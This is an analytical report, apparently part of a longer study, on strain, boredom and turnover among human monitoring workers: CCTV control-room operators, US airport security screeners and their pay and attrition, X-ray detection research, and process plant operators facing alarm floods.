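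Operators found many ways to pass the time on slow shifts. One made up names and life stories for people in the street. Others played a game where one zoomed in on a roof and a colleague guessed the building. Another operator focused a camera on a large television near a pub window and watched the remaining 25 minutes of a football match, adding his own commentary. Another used a camera to find his wife a parking space.

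Some of this is plainly disengagement. For those 25 minutes, at least one operator and one camera were not monitoring the street. But operators also learn their territory from the roof game, and knowing the regulars by sight, as many did, is part of doing the job well. Banning all of it would not necessarily make operators more attentive, since they would still be bored.

Smith interprets many of these habits as a way of coping with distressing scenes. Operators turned cameras towards sunrises, still rivers and fields of cows, and one said it was a reminder that life was "not all doom and gloom". Smith's explanation seems right for the cows, because the operator gave it, but it isn't needed for the football match.

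### Scenes that operators take home

Between long quiet periods, Smith's operators had watched suicides, stabbings and beatings, and for several of them the worst part was being unable to help. They could only call the police, keep filming and wait. One remembered watching a man kick his girlfriend in the head and leave her lying in the road. In the Home Office study, an operator without a radio link to the police described someone being beaten for half an hour while the operator tried to get through to them. The operator finally dialled 999, like any member of the public.

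A direct radio link would not have stopped either attack, but it could shorten the wait. Of the 13 rooms that Gill and Spriggs studied, nine had a police radio, and in only three could operators talk on it as well as listen. The helplessness in these accounts may therefore come partly from watching at a distance and partly from poor equipment and poor relations with the police, and an employer can fix only the last two.

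The work also affected some operators outside their shifts. One had stopped going out at night for fear of bumping into the wrong person in a taxi queue. Another worried whenever her husband was out for the evening, and a third became more suspicious of people in general. The most serious case was an operator who had spent several weeks piecing together recorded footage for a murder inquiry, then couldn't sleep for weeks and had nightmares about the victim's face. A colleague, however, found recordings easier than live footage because you know roughly what is coming.

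Reactions varied between operators, and even within one person. The woman who worried about her husband also told Smith that she never went home thinking about a man she'd seen beaten up. Other operators pretended they were watching a film, or made jokes they knew would offend outsiders. One began each shift by checking the log for good fights to watch.

Only some of these effects resemble burnout. Helplessness during an assault is close to a sense of ineffectiveness, and jokes about victims look like the detachment that protects people from exhaustion. But cynicism in burnout is directed at the job, whereas these operators had become wary of strangers and city centres. Nightmares about a victim are more like a reaction to a traumatic event. A shorter watch or a livelier task would do little to relieve the wariness or the nightmares.

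### How many burn out or leave

Interviews like these show that some operators suffer, but not what proportion do. Smith also ran a small survey of how stressful operators found the work, but his article gives no figures from it, and no burnout scores or resignation counts. He interviewed people who were still in the job, so survivor bias could partly explain why some operators said that nothing shocked them any more.

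A survey of 754 UK security workers is only a rough substitute for data on CCTV operators. It concerns violence and abuse, and a guard punched at a nightclub door has a different problem from an operator who watches it happen on a screen. The rate of distress among security workers could well be higher or lower than the rate among operators, and even a high rate would be weak evidence about boredom in the control room.

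Turnover figures from British control rooms would need careful handling because they could include job cuts. Baillie says some rooms cut staff or closed after the 2008 financial crisis. In a 2012 survey of 58 council control rooms, a third reported that their budgets had fallen, by up to 30 percent in a year. To learn whether watching makes people quit, an employer would have to exclude job cuts and compare operators with colleagues who have the same pay and rota but whose jobs don't consist of watching.

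### When software chooses the picture

Video analytics software examines camera images and alerts the operator to something unusual, such as a person climbing a fence. As of 2026, it can also search recordings for a person matching a typed description, which spares operators some of the slowest work in the control room. In the northern English control room that Baillie studied in 2019, only two of the 128 cameras were automatic, and she knew of no criminological study of how such cameras worked in practice.

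Analytics software could solve the problem of the ten-minute round, because it can examine all 200 cameras at once. Whether it improves the operator's job depends largely on how often it raises false alarms. If each camera raises one every two hours, the operator gets 100 an hour, or one every 36 seconds, and a job that had too little to do becomes frantic. At one per camera per day, the operator gets about eight an hour, which is manageable, but an operator who has dismissed 60 or 70 false alarms in a shift may dismiss a real one as well. If the software is very good, operators may stop checking the cameras it hasn't flagged.

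Schreibers and colleagues cite a warning from the US highway authorities that buying the software doesn't guarantee that operators will use it. The authorities also reported experiments in which operators made up for a detection system that was slow and missed incidents, which means that the operators were still doing much of the watching.

Better alerts could also make the job more distressing. Operators who scan the screens themselves see mostly shoppers and empty streets, and can stop to look at the sunrise. If they saw only what accurate software picked out, they would be bored less often but would spend more time watching fights, injuries and people who might jump from bridges.

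## Airport screeners: pay and staff turnover

Turnover figures for CCTV operators are scarce, but those for US airport screeners go back to the 1980s. Since then, screeners' pay has changed sharply several times while the work has stayed broadly the same. Screeners watch X-ray images, but they also search bags, pat down passengers and deal with people who are late for flights, so the figures reflect the whole job, not just time at the screen.

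### Private screeners before 2001

Until 2001, US airlines were responsible for screening, and most hired security companies to do it. GAO's *Aviation Security* (2000), a report from the audit office of the US Congress, gives turnover rates at 19 large airports for the year to April 1999. The rates ranged from 37 percent in Honolulu to 416 percent in St. Louis, and the report gives an average of 126 percent. The simple average of the 19 rates is 148 percent, so GAO presumably gave more weight to airports with more screeners.

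At one airport, 993 people trained as screeners in about a year, and only 142 of them still worked there at the end. GAO also cites a study in which about 90 percent of the screeners at any given checkpoint had less than six months' experience. Nearly everyone was leaving in places like these, so the high turnover rates didn't come from a few bad posts that people kept quitting.

Many companies started screeners at $6 an hour or less, and some paid the federal minimum of $5.15. At one airport, screeners started at $6.25 while a fast-food restaurant there offered $7. The FAA and the industry blamed turnover on low wages, poor benefits and the daily stress of the job. FAA research officials also said that companies were hiring people who lacked the abilities for the work and then found it tedious. These causes are hard to separate, because someone who finds the work tedious has little reason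 to stay when a fast-food restaurant pays more.

Turnover was 11 times as high in St. Louis as in Honolulu, but screeners did much the same work in both, so the task can't explain the difference. Local job markets probably explain some of it, because they determine how easily a screener can find a better job.

GAO also visited Belgium, Canada, France, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom, where officials put annual turnover at about 50 percent or less. At Belgium's main airport it was under 4 percent, and Belgian screeners earned the equivalent of $14 to $15 an hour. Canadian screeners, however, started at $5.34 an hour, barely above the American minimum wage. That was more than an airport fast-food restaurant paid, and the screeners had paid holidays and public health care. Pay relative to other jobs nearby may therefore matter more than the amount.

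The comparison is loose because officials were reluctant to give detailed turnover figures, and four of the five countries also trained screeners for longer than the United States did. British officials thought varied duties helped too. They said that airports that hired their own screeners could give them other security work, which improved motivation.

### San Francisco's pay rise

San Francisco's airport raised pay while private companies still employed its screeners. Its new rules set a minimum wage of $10 an hour with benefits, or $11.25 without, for staff in secure areas. Reich, Hall and Jacobs (2003), in *Living Wages and Economic Performance*, surveyed employers and workers there in 2001. Average pay for screeners had risen 55 percent, from $13,400 a year with no benefits to $20,800 with full benefits. Their annual turnover fell from 94.7 percent in April 2000 to 18.7 percent fifteen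 months later.

Ramp workers at the same airport, who handle aircraft on the ground, provide a rough comparison. According to *The Impact of Wages and Turnover on Security and Safety in Airports*, a later review of the research, entry-level pay rose by 69 percent for screeners and 27 percent for ramp workers. Turnover fell by 80 percent among screeners and 25 percent among ramp workers. The local economy was weakening by early 2001, which would have discouraged both groups from quitting but can't easily explain why turnover fell so much more among screeners.

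Besides raising pay, the airport required 40 hours of training and made it easier for unions to organise. The jobs don't seem to have become easier, though. Among all the employees the rules covered, 44 percent told Reich and colleagues that they were working harder, and 37 percent said the pace had increased. San Francisco is probably the best evidence that better pay keeps screeners in the job, and turnover there fell before the attacks of September 2001.

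### The first federal years

After those attacks, Congress created the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) and made most screeners federal employees. Full-time officers started at $28,000 a year, according to *High turnover for baggage screeners*, about twice what San Francisco's screeners had averaged before their raise.

*Union calls for investigation into TSA turnover* (Government Executive, 2008) reports attrition of 23.7 percent in 2005 and 21.2 percent in fiscal 2007. Both rates are far below the earlier 126 percent, although they cover the whole country and not only large airports. Federal employment also brought benefits, stricter background checks and more training, so the fall cannot be credited to wages alone. Turnover was still well above the government-wide average of about 8 percent.

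TSA's *Myth vs. Fact on TSO Workforce* gave a lower figure for 2007, 16.9 percent, but it counted only resignations, transfers and retirements, not dismissals.

Starting pay did not change between 2002 and 2007, but attrition fell slightly between 2005 and 2007. Something besides starting pay must have affected how many people left.

Part-time officers left at an annual rate of 50 percent, compared with 23 percent for full-time officers. Part-timers presumably spent less time at the screen, so they should have stayed longer if long hours there were the main reason officers left. GAO's *TSA Staffing Standards* lists other reasons why airports struggled to hire and keep part-timers, including the lack of benefits, competition from other employers and airports that were hard to reach by public transport. But part-time jobs also attract people who don't plan to stay, so the comparison doesn't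 rule out screen work as a cause of turnover.

In Government Executive's *TSA Tackles Turnover* (2008), TSA Deputy Administrator Gale Rossides blames turnover on the work, saying that many recruits found the job "more physically demanding than they expected", from lifting luggage to studying X-ray images for hours.

### Recruits who left within six months

In 2019 the inspector general of the Department of Homeland Security, TSA's parent department, published an audit of how TSA hired and kept its officers. Defense One's *One in Five TSA Screeners Quits Within Six Months* (2019) reports that TSA hired 9,600 officers in fiscal 2017 and lost nearly 8,100. The auditors found that about one in five new recruits, or about 1,900 people, left within six months. TSA disputed this and put the share at 16 percent, or about 1,500 people.

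Overall attrition was about 17 percent. Entry-level officers earned around $35,000, and TSA officials told the auditors that in some cities people could earn more working in a shop or a sandwich bar. GAO had heard much the same about fast-food restaurants 19 years earlier. *The TSA Workforce Crisis* (Kelly, 2019), the acting inspector general's testimony to Congress, reported that TSA's pay at two airports that had trouble hiring was as much as 31 percent below the city's per capita income.

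Kelly also describes exit surveys from more than 10,000 people who left between 2012 and 2017. Their most common complaints were about career advancement, management, schedules and pay. Boredom at the screen was not among them, but people may not mention boredom if the form doesn't ask about it.

The people who left within six months may have had different reasons. Recruits know the starting pay before they accept the job, but they learn what the shifts, managers and searches are like only once they start. Airport officials told the auditors that some new officers left because they hadn't understood the schedule or the daily tasks, such as pat-downs. Very early departures may therefore have more to do with the work than with the pay, though recruits can also leave for a better offer. Exit surveys from people with less than six months' experience might have shown which reason mattered more,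 but TSA had not fully analysed them.

### The 2023 raise

In July 2023 TSA introduced a pay plan that brought its salaries into line with those of other federal agencies. An officer who is also a union representative said single mothers at her airport had needed government assistance to get by on the old pay. TSA's *One year later* (2024) reports attrition before and after the change.

| | 2022 | 2023 | 2024, as of July |
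|---|---|---|---|
| All TSA staff | 15.7% | 11.5% | 7.8% |
| Officers only | 17.1% | 12.5% | 8.6% |

The TSA and the union give different starting figures for attrition because they count different people. The TSA's headline rate of 15.7 percent covers all employees, including managers and air marshals. *TSA Modernization* (Kelley, 2026), testimony by the president of the American Federation of Government Employees, gives a rate of 17.1 percent for officers alone. Attrition fell by about half on either measure.

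The 2024 figures are ambiguous because TSA described them as the rates "so far this year". If 8.6 percent is an annual rate, officer attrition did halve. If it is the share of officers who had left since the fiscal year began in October, the full-year rate would be about 11.5 percent. If it counts only departures since January, the full-year rate would be about 17 percent, which is no improvement.

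Later departure figures make the last possibility unlikely. *Oversight Hearing* (McNeill, 2026), testimony by the official then running TSA, reports about 1,110 officer departures in October and November 2025, over 25 percent more than a year earlier. That means fewer than 890 officers left in those months of 2024. The union contract covered 47,000 officers, according to Bloomberg Government's *TSA Tries to Sidestep Court Order by Canceling Union Again*, so officers were leaving at a rate of about 11 percent a year in late 2024. Turnover therefore did fall after 2022, but the drop may have been closer to a third than a half.

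The raise probably caused a good part of the fall in attrition. A new seven-year union contract also improved conditions, but TSA and the union didn't conclude it until May 2024, after most of the fall. The job market is a stronger rival explanation. Americans were quitting at close to record rates in 2022 and much less often by 2024, so TSA would probably have lost fewer people even without the raise. But the 2019 audit had also found attrition of about 17 percent, so 2022 was not an unusually bad year for TSA.

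### Working without pay

TSA officers worked without pay for 43 days during the government shutdown from 1 October to 12 November 2025. Some faced late fees, eviction notices or the loss of childcare. McNeill told Congress that many of those who resigned blamed the missed pay, the stress and the uncertainty.

A second long shutdown, this time of the Department of Homeland Security alone, began on 14 February 2026 and lasted 75 days. During the shutdown, the administration eventually ordered the department to pay its staff. By late March, the share of officers absent on a given day had risen from 4 to 11 percent nationally and passed 40 percent at several airports, according to the *Hearing Report* (2026) of AAAE, an association of airport managers. Kelley puts the usual rate lower, at under 2 percent. He says officers stayed away because they couldn't pay for transport or childcare, and many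 took second jobs. These absences had little to do with boredom or fatigue at the screen.

The number of resignations is less dramatic. The table turns each count of departures into an annual rate, assuming 47,000 officers.

| Period | Officers who left | Annual pace |
|---|---|---|
| October and November 2024 | Under 890 | About 11% |
| October and November 2025, including 43 unpaid days | About 1,110 | About 14% |
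| 14 February to 24 March 2026 | 480 | About 10% |
| The whole 75-day shutdown of 2026 | At least 1,000 | At least 10% |

Even in autumn 2025, officers left at a slower pace than in 2022, when TSA paid them less but on time. During the second shutdown, the pace was close to normal. However, some of the 2026 counts may cover only resignations, and officers who have decided to leave may wait until they find another job. TSA's head raised the possibility of such a delay in 2019, after attrition had fallen following a 35-day shutdown.

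The latest attrition rate is much higher than any of these. At a House hearing on 16 April 2026, McNeill said that officer attrition was nearing 25 percent, according to a second AAAE *Hearing Report* (2026). At 25 percent, TSA would lose about 980 officers a month, roughly twice the number implied by the counts for the shutdown. The figure may be a misstatement of the 25 percent rise in departures the previous autumn. Until TSA publishes a full-year rate, it is safer to say that attrition rose in late 2025 than that it reached 25 percent.

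The job itself got worse during the shutdowns, so they do not isolate the effect of pay on turnover. Passengers at some airports waited more than four and a half hours, and TSA reported a 500 percent increase in assaults on officers. Officers also had reason to fear losing their jobs, because the administration's 2027 budget proposed cutting 8,400 officer positions and transferring screening at small airports to private companies.

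Officers were also losing their union rights. The administration moved to end collective bargaining in February 2025 and told staff this would not affect their raises (Government Executive, 2025). A court blocked the decision in June, but TSA announced a second attempt in December. Kelley blames the departures on this dispute and the privatisation plans, as well as the missed pay. Monthly departure figures for the spring and summer of 2025 would help test his view, because officers were then fighting for their union but still being paid.

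Private companies still screen passengers at about 20 US airports, and their staff did not miss a paycheck during the 2026 shutdown, according to HSToday's *TSA Warns Shutdown Has Pushed Agency to “Damage Control Mode”*. These screeners do the same work as the federal officers, so comparing resignations in the two groups would be a better test of the effect of missed pay than comparing TSA's resignations with those of a year earlier.

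### What the record shows about cause

Turnover was far lower after San Francisco's raise and after the move to federal employment, fell again around the 2023 raise, and rose when pay stopped in autumn 2025. This is unlikely to be a coincidence, so pay very probably affects how many screeners leave. These cases don't show how large the effect is, because something else also changed each time.

The record is even weaker evidence about the effects of watching, because screeners spent part of their shifts looking at X-ray images throughout, so there is no period without that work to compare. Turnover of around 10 percent suggests that most people can tolerate the job when the pay is reasonable, but it doesn't show that they are doing well. A raise can keep an officer who finds the work exhausting and can't earn as much elsewhere, so strain among the remaining staff could even increase as turnover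 falls.

Officers had many complaints besides pay. In 2022 TSA ranked 427th out of 432 federal workplaces. GAO's *Transportation Security Administration Could Further Improve Officer Engagement* (2024) analysed survey answers from 14,223 officers and interviews with staff at five airports. It identified five main influences on officers' engagement, meaning their sense of purpose in the job: how managers handled and rewarded performance, career development, work-life balance, communication, and whether anyone acted on officers' suggestions. TSA had tried to improve all five, but GAO found that problems remained with each.

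GAO collected those answers and interviews before the July 2023 raise, so they can't show which complaints better pay resolved. The engagement score comes largely from questions about leaders, supervisors and motivation, so it is unsurprising that management mattered so much. The survey was a general one for federal employees and was unlikely to pick up anything specific to watching a screen.

A newer complaint is about chairs, which TSA began removing in late September 2026 from the posts where officers check passengers' identity documents. TSA said it wanted these officers "on their feet and alert", according to ABC News' *TSA officers told to stand, chairs banned at airport checkpoints nationwide* (2026). The union replied that officers stand and walk on hard floors all day and need the chairs for their safety. *Trump removes chairs for TSA agents* (Rogelberg, 2026) reported that the union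 also said TSA had not consulted it. The dispute continued into October.

The ban covers document checkers and not the officers at the X-ray screens, and TSA's statement gave no evidence that standing keeps people alert. The ban slightly reduces the document checkers' control over how they work, which would be a source of strain under Karasek's model. Even if more of them resign in the coming months, it will be hard to tell how many left because of the chairs, since they have also been through two long shutdowns and a fight over their union in less than two years.

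## Airport screeners: strain and detection at the X-ray screen

Turnover figures cover a screener's whole job, but some researchers have studied the X-ray position itself, measuring how many threats officers catch and how they feel afterwards.

### One bag every seven seconds

The screener looks at an X-ray image of a bag and either clears the bag or sends it for a search. Objects in the image overlap, and a banned item can be anything from a pair of long scissors to a home-made bomb. In *Time on task and task load in visual inspection*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2023) studied screeners at an international airport. The screeners had at most 20 seconds per image and took less than four on average. When they saw something suspicious, they marked it on the image and chose a threat category. They sent 11 to 12 percent of bags for a search.

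Screeners saw an average of 8.7 images a minute, according to *Science & Security Issue 29* (2023), a newsletter from CASRA, a Swiss organisation that researches airport security and supplies training software. CASRA's chairman, Adrian Schwaninger, co-wrote the study. At that pace a screener judges about 175 bags in 20 minutes and sends about 20 for a search. Most screeners will probably never see a real bomb. In the same newsletter, Sven Blumenschein of FraSec, a security company at Frankfurt airport, says screeners there usually find mundane items such as oversized liquid containers and petrol lighters.

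### Why rare threats are easy to miss

People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes the experiment by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues that started much of this research. Their volunteers missed 7 percent of targets when half the images contained one, and 30 percent when only 1 percent of images did.

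When targets are rare, people want stronger evidence before they call something a target, and they may also give up the search sooner. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, attribute the effect mainly to greater caution, not to people being less able to tell targets from other objects. Like automation complacency, and unlike the vigilance decrement, the low-prevalence effect can be present from the first bag of an officer's shift.

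Professionals are also affected. Caruso and colleagues cite studies in which security officers and radiologists searched for rare targets much as novices did. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) lists several obvious remedies that have failed, including making people wait before they answer and showing them which parts of the image they haven't looked at.

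### Fictional threats

Airports try to counter the effect with threat image projection. The software inserts an X-ray image of a weapon or bomb into the image of a real passenger's bag, or shows a complete image of a bag containing one. Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2015/1998* (2015), the screener must get no warning beforehand. A message then reveals the fictional threat, whether or not the screener caught it, and the system must be able to store each screener's results for at least 12 months.

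At the airport that Buser and colleagues studied, about one image in 45 contained a fictional threat, so a screener encountered one roughly every five minutes. Screeners caught about 86 percent of them. These test images give screeners regular feedback and employers a measure of detection.

An individual officer's monthly score is imprecise, however. Officers on ordinary 20-minute sessions saw an average of 175 fictional threats in about four months, or about 44 a month. With so few, an officer with a true hit rate of 86 percent could score from about 75 to 96 percent in a month by chance. Becker and colleagues report that US officers whose monthly performance drops below a set standard must take remedial training. If US officers see as few fictional threats as the officers in this study, some capable ones will have to take the training.

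Fictional threats may also help officers find real ones. Becker and colleagues tested a similar idea on 102 students, who searched for a letter T that appeared in only 10 percent of displays. When the experimenters mixed in 50 extra displays that each contained a T, and gave feedback on those, the students missed fewer Ts in the ordinary displays without raising more false alarms. But in a second experiment, with two kinds of target, the benefit was mainly for the kind that appeared often in the extra displays.

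If the same is true at airports, fictional threats help officers find guns and knives like those in the image library, but help less with a bomb that looks like nothing in it. The 86 percent hit rate may then overstate the share of unfamiliar threats officers would catch. Even with the fictional threats added, only about 2 percent of images contain a threat. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* describes studies in which people caught a smaller share of targets when about 2 percent of images contained one than when half did.

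### The 20-minute limit

The European Commission also limits time at the screen. Officers "shall normally not spend more than 20 minutes continuously reviewing images", and must then spend at least ten minutes away from image review. They can search bags or direct passengers during that time. The limit covers cabin and hold baggage, but only when images arrive without interruption. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/449* (2026) amended many other parts of the rules but did not change this limit.

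The origin of the 20-minute figure is unclear. Buser and colleagues, who asked an airport security expert, report that it is believed to come from laboratory research on the vigilance decrement. In those experiments people usually wait for one simple signal, whereas screeners search a cluttered image for many possible threats.

Buser, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2020) first tested the limit in a simulation. Screeners inspected bags for an hour, either without stopping or with a ten-minute break after every 20 minutes. Detection did not fall in either group and the breaks did not improve it, but screeners who worked without breaks reported slightly more distress.

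The four-month field study involved about 50 officers who regularly worked at one checkpoint. The researchers randomly assigned them to two groups. One group screened in sessions of about 20 minutes. The other could screen for up to an hour, with instructions to stop if they could no longer concentrate. The results cover the 41 officers who completed at least eight sessions. All of them viewed the images in a separate room near the checkpoint.

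| | Up to 60 minutes | About 20 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Officers | 22 | 19 |
| Average session | 34.7 minutes | 20.8 minutes |
| Images per officer | 13,073 | 7,836 |
| Fictional threats caught | 85.5% | 85.7% |
| Bags sent for a search | 11.3% | 12.0% |
| Time per image | 3.6 seconds | 3.8 seconds |

The differences in the last three rows are small enough to be due to chance. Within the longer sessions, the hit rate did not decline significantly over time when images came slowly or at the average pace, but it fell when they came at about 12 a minute. As a session went on, officers decided a little faster and sent slightly fewer bags for a search.

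Buser and colleagues think hard-pressed officers save effort by looking more briefly and reporting fewer threats. These results don't fit either of the older accounts of vigilance well. If boredom were the cause, detection should have fallen most when there was least to look at, and officers who were simply running out of attention should not have become faster.

Officers viewed only 15 percent of images at the high pace, so the overall drop in detection was small. Differences between officers explained 5.5 times as much of the variation in hit rate as session time, pace, date and time of day combined.

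An earlier study by Renata Meuter and Philippe Lacherez, which Buser and colleagues summarise, gives the 20-minute limit more support. It also used fictional threats at a working airport. When officers handled more than 5.4 images a minute, their hit rate fell from 94 percent at the start to 92 percent after 20 minutes and 87 percent after 30. The share of threats they missed roughly doubled, mostly after the 20-minute mark.

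Yet 5.4 images a minute is well below the average pace in the later study, where detection held up. The quiet room and the freedom to stop may explain the difference. That freedom also biases the results for the later minutes upward, because officers who felt tired had already left the screen. But officers ended only 129 of the 1,170 longer sessions for reasons of their own, so this bias is probably modest.

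Longer sessions did not appear to cause more strain. Officers filled in a stress questionnaire every three weeks, straight after a session, and those on longer sessions reported no more distress or worry than the others. They reported more engagement, perhaps because they could decide when to stop or because they spent more time away from the checkpoint. Fifteen of them answered a final survey. On average they found it hard to continue after 39 minutes and thought 32 minutes was the best length.

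Buser and colleagues suggest allowing screening sessions of 30 to 40 minutes if studies at other airports find the same. That seems reasonable for a quiet room where officers can stop when they need to. The case is much weaker for a noisy checkpoint, or for 40-minute sessions that officers can't cut short, because the researchers tested neither.

### Exhaustion across a whole workforce

Burnout takes longer to develop than the distress a questionnaire detects after one session. *Emotional Exhaustion and Job Satisfaction in Airport Security Officers* (Baeriswyl, Krause and Schwaninger, 2016) reports a survey of the screeners at an airport in a German-speaking country, using the job demands-resources model. The researchers got usable answers from 61 percent of the workforce and analysed those of 1,127 officers who screened passengers and cabin baggage.

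The table gives correlations, where 0 means no link and 1 or −1 a perfect one.

| | Emotional exhaustion | Job satisfaction |
|---|---|---|
| Time pressure from a heavy workload | 0.40 | −0.06 |
| Support from the supervisor | −0.27 | 0.29 |
| Work interfering with home life | 0.61 | −0.25 |
| Time in the job | 0.12 | −0.26 |

Much as the model predicts, screeners with heavier workloads tended to be more exhausted, and those with supportive supervisors tended to be more satisfied. Workload and supervisor support together explained 22 percent of the variation in exhaustion and 11 percent of the variation in satisfaction. Adding work's interference with home life raised these figures to 49 and 15 percent. But exhausted screeners are also likely to say that work interferes with home life, so some of the increase may reflect the effects of exhaustion rather than its causes.

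The officers tended to agree that they were under constant time pressure, averaging 3.3 on a scale from 1 to 4, where 4 meant strong agreement. They also scored 3.4 out of 5 for exhaustion, but without a comparison group we can't tell whether that is unusual.

Baeriswyl and colleagues measured workload with a single question. They did not ask about the need for constant attention or about difficult passengers, and they recommend studying both next. The screeners' exhaustion could therefore come from the X-ray screen, the passengers or short staffing. The researchers also asked everything in one questionnaire, so common-method bias may have inflated the correlations.

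About two thirds of the officers had worked there for at least seven years. Those who had served longer were somewhat more exhausted and clearly less satisfied. Survivor bias would normally make veterans look better than newcomers, so the job may well wear people down over the years. But the veterans may have joined when conditions were better, or had fewer chances to leave.

### What an airport loses when screeners leave

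Basic training at Frankfurt takes eight weeks, according to Blumenschein, and officers in Germany must then practise on X-ray images for 20 minutes every week. An employer with 100 screeners that replaces 20 of them a year has to provide 160 weeks of basic training, or about three working years. If its turnover were 126 percent, as at large US airports in the late 1990s, it would have to provide more than 1,000 weeks.

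The training matters because familiar objects can be hard to recognise in an X-ray. *Traditional Visual Search vs. X-Ray Image Inspection in Students and Professionals* explains that officers identify a threat by matching it to pictures stored in memory. Knowing what harmless objects look like also helps. In *Improved X-ray baggage screening sensitivity with ‘targetless’ search training*, novices who had learned to recognise 14 categories of permitted items could then search simulated bags effectively.

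The effect of experience is harder to measure. Wolfe's volunteers missed 30 percent of targets when 1 percent of images contained one, while the working officers in the field study missed about 14 percent when 2 percent did. The two studies used different images, tasks and target rates, so training may explain only part of that gap. Many European airports also test applicants' visual abilities before hiring them, so officers may have been better than average before they started.

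In the field study, two groups of serving officers had almost identical hit rates, although one averaged 3.7 years in the job and the other 2.8. This weakly suggests that most of the improvement with experience comes early.

If so, the effect of turnover on detection depends heavily on the share of officers who are new. Suppose officers catch 75 percent of fictional threats in their first six months and 86 percent after that. A checkpoint where 5 percent of officers are that new would catch about 85 percent. One where 90 percent are new, as in the United States in the 1990s, would catch about 76 percent.

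### Remote rooms and automatic detection

By 2023 some of FraSec's officers checked X-ray images in a separate room instead of at the checkpoint. Blumenschein says they concentrate better there and get through bags faster, sometimes so fast that passengers back up at the body search. They also avoid difficult passengers, but they lose variety because they no longer rotate through other positions. In the field study, officers took a break or moved to another position after each session, so its reassuring results don't cover someone who spends a whole shift in the separate room.

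Newer scanners produce three-dimensional images that officers can turn to see an object from another side, which reduces repeat checks. They also raise an alarm when they detect explosives. The European Civil Aviation Conference's list of explosive detection systems for cabin baggage was 32 pages long in July 2026 (ECAC, 2026). Officers still have to look for guns and knives, and they may look less carefully when the machine has raised no alarm.

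Airports can also have software check some bags instead of officers. The European Commission's consolidated rules (2023) require either a screener or "auto clear" software to check each image. Using the software would leave officers with fewer images, but real threats would still be rare. If one bag in a million contained a bomb and the software correctly cleared 90 percent of all bags, only one in every 100,000 of the remaining bags would contain a bomb.

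The effect on strain would depend on what the employer did with the time saved. Officers could have shorter sessions or more time for each image. But if the employer cut staff and sent each remaining officer images from several checkpoints, the pace could rise to the 12 images a minute at which detection fell in the field study. The bags left for officers to judge would probably also be harder, with fewer easy ones in between.

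## Process plant operators: quiet shifts and alarm floods

Unlike airport screeners, who judge a fairly steady stream of bags, operators of refineries, chemical works and power stations can have almost nothing to do for most of a night and then, within a minute, more than anyone could do. They also tend to earn good money and stay for many years, so low pay is less likely to cause any strain among them.

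### From hours of checking to minutes of crisis

A console operator watches screens that show the temperatures, pressures, flows and levels in one part of the plant. Automatic controllers keep most of them steady. On a quiet night the operator checks trends, makes small corrections and talks by radio to the outside operators, who walk around the plant and turn valves by hand. When a compressor stops or lightning strikes, dozens of readings move at once. The operator has to work out what failed first, decide whether to keep the unit running, and carry out the right steps while the phone rings.

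Afzal, Prouzeau and colleagues (2022), in *Investigating Cognitive Load in Energy Network Control Rooms*, measured how much operators' mental load can vary. They followed three operators in Brisbane who help run eastern Australia's electricity network, two at a time, through simulated emergencies and ordinary shifts. After each simulation session, the operators rated eight kinds of mental demand from 0 to 100 for each phase, and the researchers averaged the eight ratings.

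In a simulated bushfire, an operator with less than a year's experience gave the five phases of the first session average workload ratings of 10, 53, 45, 10 and 90. Two of the phases were nearly empty and one was close to the limit, although the mean of about 42 suggests a moderately busy job. The ratings of a colleague with 15 years' experience went from 31 to 100 in the same session, and after the next one the colleague said there had been too much to do to finish every task.

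Averaging across people can also mislead. In a simulated cyberattack, one operator's rating fell from 71 to 15 once the team had discovered the attack, while the other's rose from 59 to 81. The average for the pair fell from 65 to 48, even though the operator dealing with the attack had more to do than before. Afzal and colleagues attribute the difference to how the two divided the work.

Some of the operators' workload in a crisis came from the control room's design. The emergency procedures were Word documents in folders of hundreds, so operators had to search for the right one and then follow it across seven screens.

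The same data weakly suggest that the routine work of quiet periods was dull. The newest operator scored between 35 and 45 out of 50 for positive feelings, such as being alert and active, before and after the simulations, but only 25 to 31 around real shifts. These scores come from one person, and the novelty of the simulations may have raised the higher ones. The study also did not measure burnout or sleep.

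An employer may use average workload to decide how many operators to keep, but almost any control room would look overstaffed on an ordinary night. Around 2000, Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), noticed that a number of chemical sites were cutting their operating teams. It commissioned Brabazon and Conlin to develop a way of checking such cuts. *Assessing the safety of staffing arrangements for process operations* (2001) describes their method, which concentrates on whether the team could cope with a dangerous upset.

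### How many alarms one operator can handle

An alarm signals that a reading has passed a limit and the operator needs to respond. Engineers once had to wire each alarm to its own lamp on a panel, but modern control software lets them add one in moments, and large plants now have thousands.

The best-known guidance is publication 191 of the Engineering Equipment and Materials Users Association (EEMUA), an industry body. The publication grades alarm rates for a single operator.

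| Situation | Alarms per operator | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Steady running | More than 1 a minute | Very likely unacceptable |
| Steady running | 1 every 2 minutes | Probably too demanding |
| Steady running | 1 every 5 minutes | Manageable |
| Steady running | Fewer than 1 every 10 minutes | Very likely acceptable |
| First 10 minutes after an upset | More than 100 | Definitely excessive |
| First 10 minutes after an upset | 20 to 100 | Hard to cope with |
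| First 10 minutes after an upset | Fewer than 10 | Should be manageable |

Human Factors 101's *Alarm management* gives the strictest grade in each group as the benchmark: no more than one alarm every ten minutes in steady running and fewer than ten in the first ten minutes of an upset. The American standard, ISA-18.2, is very similar and lists about 150 alarms a day as acceptable and about 300 as the most an operator can manage.

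An alarm flood is a burst of alarms that arrive faster than an operator can deal with them. The IChemE Safety Centre, part of Britain's Institution of Chemical Engineers, uses a definition drawn from ISA-18.2, in which a flood starts when an operator gets more than ten alarms in ten minutes and ends when the rate drops below five in ten minutes. At the starting threshold, the operator has a minute to understand each alarm, decide what to do and do it.

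Upsets need their own benchmark because an average over the shift would hide them. If an operator gets one alarm every 20 minutes for almost all of a 12-hour shift, and 200 alarms in the remaining ten minutes, the total is about 235 alarms. That is an average of one every three minutes, which falls between "manageable" and "probably too demanding". But the workload was easy for nearly the whole shift, and for ten minutes it was more than anyone could have kept up with.

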